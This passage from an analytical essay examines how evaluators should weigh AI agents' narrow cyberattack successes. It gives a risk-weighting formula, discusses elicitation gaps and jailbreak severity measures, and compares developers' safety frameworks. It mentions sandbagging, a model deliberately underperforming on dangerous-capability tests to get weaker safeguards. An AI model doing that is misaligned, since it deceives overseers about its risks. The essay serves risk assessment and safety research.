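| Picks a target with the vulnerable configuration, ten tries | Over 99.9% | 57% |
| Attacks one random target, one try | 8% | 8% |
| Attacks one random target, ten tries | 10% | 57% |
| Attacks a new random target on each of ten tries | 57% | 57% |

For a random target, ten independent tries give the specialist a chance of

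0.1 × (1 − 0.2¹⁰) ≈ 10%,

because nine targets in ten are out of its reach however often it tries. For the generalist, the chance is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%, and it keeps rising with more tries.

An attacker who can choose any target should prefer the specialist, because the generalist would need 20 tries to match what the specialist achieves in one. The generalist is usually the better choice for an attacker who must get into one particular organisation and can keep trying. Retries favour the generalist only when they are aimed at the same target. As the last row shows, an attacker who moves to a new random target after each failure has an 8% chance per try with either agent.

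This assumes that attempts on the same target are independent. If the generalist's 8% depended on a hidden feature of individual machines, repeated attempts on one machine would help it much less. A defender who notices the first failed attempt could also prevent the rest.

### A weighting rule

To turn the example into a rule, evaluators need a threat model, which describes who would misuse the capability, against which targets, and with what resources. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk from four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The choice of target affects the probability of success and sometimes the damage.

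Call a sustained effort against one target a campaign, and define:

- q: the share of targets that have the vulnerable configuration
- c: the share of campaigns in which the attacker can pick out a vulnerable target
- p: the agent's chance of success per try on a vulnerable target
- k: the number of tries in a campaign
- r: the chance that the attacker gets the agent to succeed on some other configuration by adapting it, for example with better tools or expert help
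- D: the damage from one success

In a share c of campaigns, the attacker chooses a vulnerable target. In the remaining 1 − c, the target is vulnerable with probability q, as it would be if it were random. The share of campaigns against vulnerable targets is therefore

m = c + (1 − c)q.

On a vulnerable target, the chance of success is pass@k, or 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for independent tries. On any other target, the attacker succeeds only by adapting the agent. The probability that a campaign succeeds is

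S = m[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] + (1 − m)r,

and the expected harm per year is

H = number of attackers × campaigns per attacker × S × D.

If adaptation is impossible, a brittle success has weight m relative to one that works everywhere. The weight is 1 when attackers can always find a vulnerable target (c = 1) and falls to q when they never can (c = 0).

For the specialist, q = 0.1 and p = 0.8. With ten tries, success on a vulnerable target is almost certain, so the result depends on c and r.

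| Campaigns in which the attacker can pick a vulnerable target (c) | Specialist, no adaptation | Specialist, adaptation works 20% of the time | Generalist, no adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 28% | 57% |
| 25% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| 50% | 55% | 64% | 57% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 57% |

Without adaptation, the specialist is the more dangerous agent when attackers can pick a vulnerable target in more than about 52% of campaigns. With a 20% chance of adaptation, the threshold falls to 40%. If each campaign allows only one try and adaptation is impossible, the specialist is more dangerous whenever c is above zero.

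In one ransomware scenario from a companion to Murray and colleagues' paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of attacks succeed, and each success does $0.8 million of damage, for a total of about $102 million a year. If attacks succeeded 64% of the time on a tenth of victims and never on the rest, the average success rate would still be 6.4%, and random attacks would still do $102 million of damage. But if the groups could aim every attack at the vulnerable tenth, the total would be about $1 billion, provided there were enough such victims and they were just as lucrative.

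That proviso matters because D can vary between configurations. Attackers gain little from finding vulnerable machines if the only ones are old computers that nobody uses for anything important, but even a small q is serious if those machines run a hospital's equipment. When damage varies, evaluators should multiply each of the two terms in S by its own damage instead of using one D.

The rule is only as accurate as its inputs. Evaluators can estimate p from test runs, with the usual sampling error, but they should exclude invalid successes because a copied answer doesn't help against a real target. They may be able to estimate q from records of which software versions people use, though it will change as people install updates. The values of c and r are mostly guesswork. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range for each uncertain factor and combine the ranges by simulation, which at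 least lets others challenge the guesses.

When a success could kill many people, a developer that knows little about c should assume it is high. An attacker with a strong motive will put effort into finding a vulnerable target, and guessing too low is much worse than adding some unnecessary safeguards. When the likely harm is modest and defenders benefit a lot from the model, a middling estimate is easier to justify.

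### Why failing on variants doesn't show that an agent is safe

The agent failed on every other configuration in the test, but it may have failed for reasons that an attacker could remove. Those failures alone therefore don't justify setting r to zero.

An agent may fail because the evaluators didn't give it good enough tools or enough time. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of flaws. When other researchers gave the same model a new harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A hint about what had changed also helped agents in Singh and colleagues' terminal tasks, and a human attacker could easily supply such a hint.

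Mythos Preview may have gone from failure to success in this way. Anthropic's April card reports that an early version failed an outside partner's simulated attack on industrial equipment within its token limit. By June, AISI had reported that Mythos Preview completed such a simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. If this was the same simulation, as seems likely, the April result would have been a bad basis for setting r to zero. However, the April card doesn't identify the simulation, and the two tests may also have used different versions of the model.

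An agent can also waste its effort on the wrong approach. In the Firefox test, Sonnet 4.6's rate of full or partial success rose from 4.4% to 12.0% without the two easiest bugs. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet recognised those bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and explored the others more thoroughly once those two were gone. If so, the original test understated its ability, and an attacker could have got better results by telling it to ignore those two bugs.

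A model might also recognise a test of a dangerous skill and do badly on purpose so that its developers apply weaker safeguards, which researchers call sandbagging. If it did so only on some variants, it would look brittle. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* also lists more benign causes of poor performance, such as a trained reluctance to do harmful tasks or a habit of imitating human methods that don't suit the model. Training the model on the dangerous task itself can remove these habits, but only if they also appear on the training tasks and lower the model's reward there.

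Researchers disagree about whether a model's failure on a test can ever count as evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the evaluators drew out its full abilities. They accept that for misuse by people, a failure could in principle be informative if the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out those abilities. Redwood Research is more optimistic that evaluators can meet this condition in some cases. For instance, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than the lone terrorists it stands in for.

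Redwood Research's position seems right for amateurs who reach a model through its developer's servers, because the developer can watch for newly published methods and test the model again. The argument is much weaker for governments with large budgets and secret methods. It is weaker still if the developer has published the model's weights or someone has stolen them, because attackers could then work on the model for years and nobody could take it back.

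The evidence from variants can therefore justify discounting a success when assessing the risk from some attackers but not others. Before discounting it, evaluators should at least rerun the failed variants with a larger budget, better tools and expert hints. If the agent still fails, a low r is reasonable for attackers with fewer resources than the evaluators had.

### How current safety frameworks treat narrow successes

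Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks that link the results of dangerous-capability evaluations to safeguards. Murray and colleagues write that these frameworks base their thresholds on what a model can do instead of the risk it creates. They add that analyses based on capability often miss the behaviour of attackers and the specific targets involved. These factors determine c and q.

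Anthropic's framework has two levels for cyberattacks. According to the September card, a Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known kinds of attack but depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model conducts operations entirely by itself, develops new offensive capabilities and adapts to keep its access. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, although it scored 98.0% in the Firefox test, partly because the company had not yet seen novel offensive capability.

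A brittle agent would have trouble meeting the Tier 2 description, which requires an agent to adapt. But the summary of the tiers gives no minimum success rate or number of configurations, and no rule for a success that disappears when evaluators remove one or two bugs. It is therefore unclear whether an agent that carried out a complete, novel attack on a single kind of network would belong in Tier 2.

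Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's cyber capabilities, though the company says in the April card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks, did not require this. Anthropic's explanation emphasises the model's ability to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, which is evidence that those capabilities are broad. In the card's chapter on cyber risk, Anthropic doesn't say whether or how much the drop from 72.4% to 4.4% affected the decision.

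Anthropic does explicitly consider breadth when it rates the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. One of its four measures is how many distinct offensive tasks a jailbreak works on. The June card explains that a universal jailbreak is more worrying than one for a single task because it allows harm on a larger scale without repeated effort. By then, a public competition had produced about 100,000 attempts but only two successful jailbreaks, each for a single task. Anthropic cited this result in support of its safeguards, but acknowledged that participants had no automated access and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block.

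In effect, this discounts narrow successes, so it is open to the same objection as any other such discount. A jailbreak that unlocks only one task is just as useful to an attacker who needs only that task. Anthropic's other three measures partly address this, since they cover how much the attacker gains, how much work the attack takes and how easily others could discover the method. A similar set of measures for capabilities would come close to the weighting rule.

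AISI attaches conditions to its conclusions instead of discounting a score. It judged Mythos 5 capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once it has access to them. For industrial systems, where the model had made only limited progress, AISI drew no strong conclusion in either direction. AISI thus shows readers where the success applies without treating the failures as proof of safety. Readers still have to find out how common such networks are and how easily attackers could get that first access.

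Official bodies such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advise assessing risk by worst-case statistics, but evaluators need to apply this advice carefully when the capability is dangerous. The worst case for an agent that handles payments is the variant on which it fails most often, whereas for an agent that attacks networks it is the variant on which it succeeds most often. An evaluator who reported the network attacker's lowest score would be reporting the risk to the safest target.
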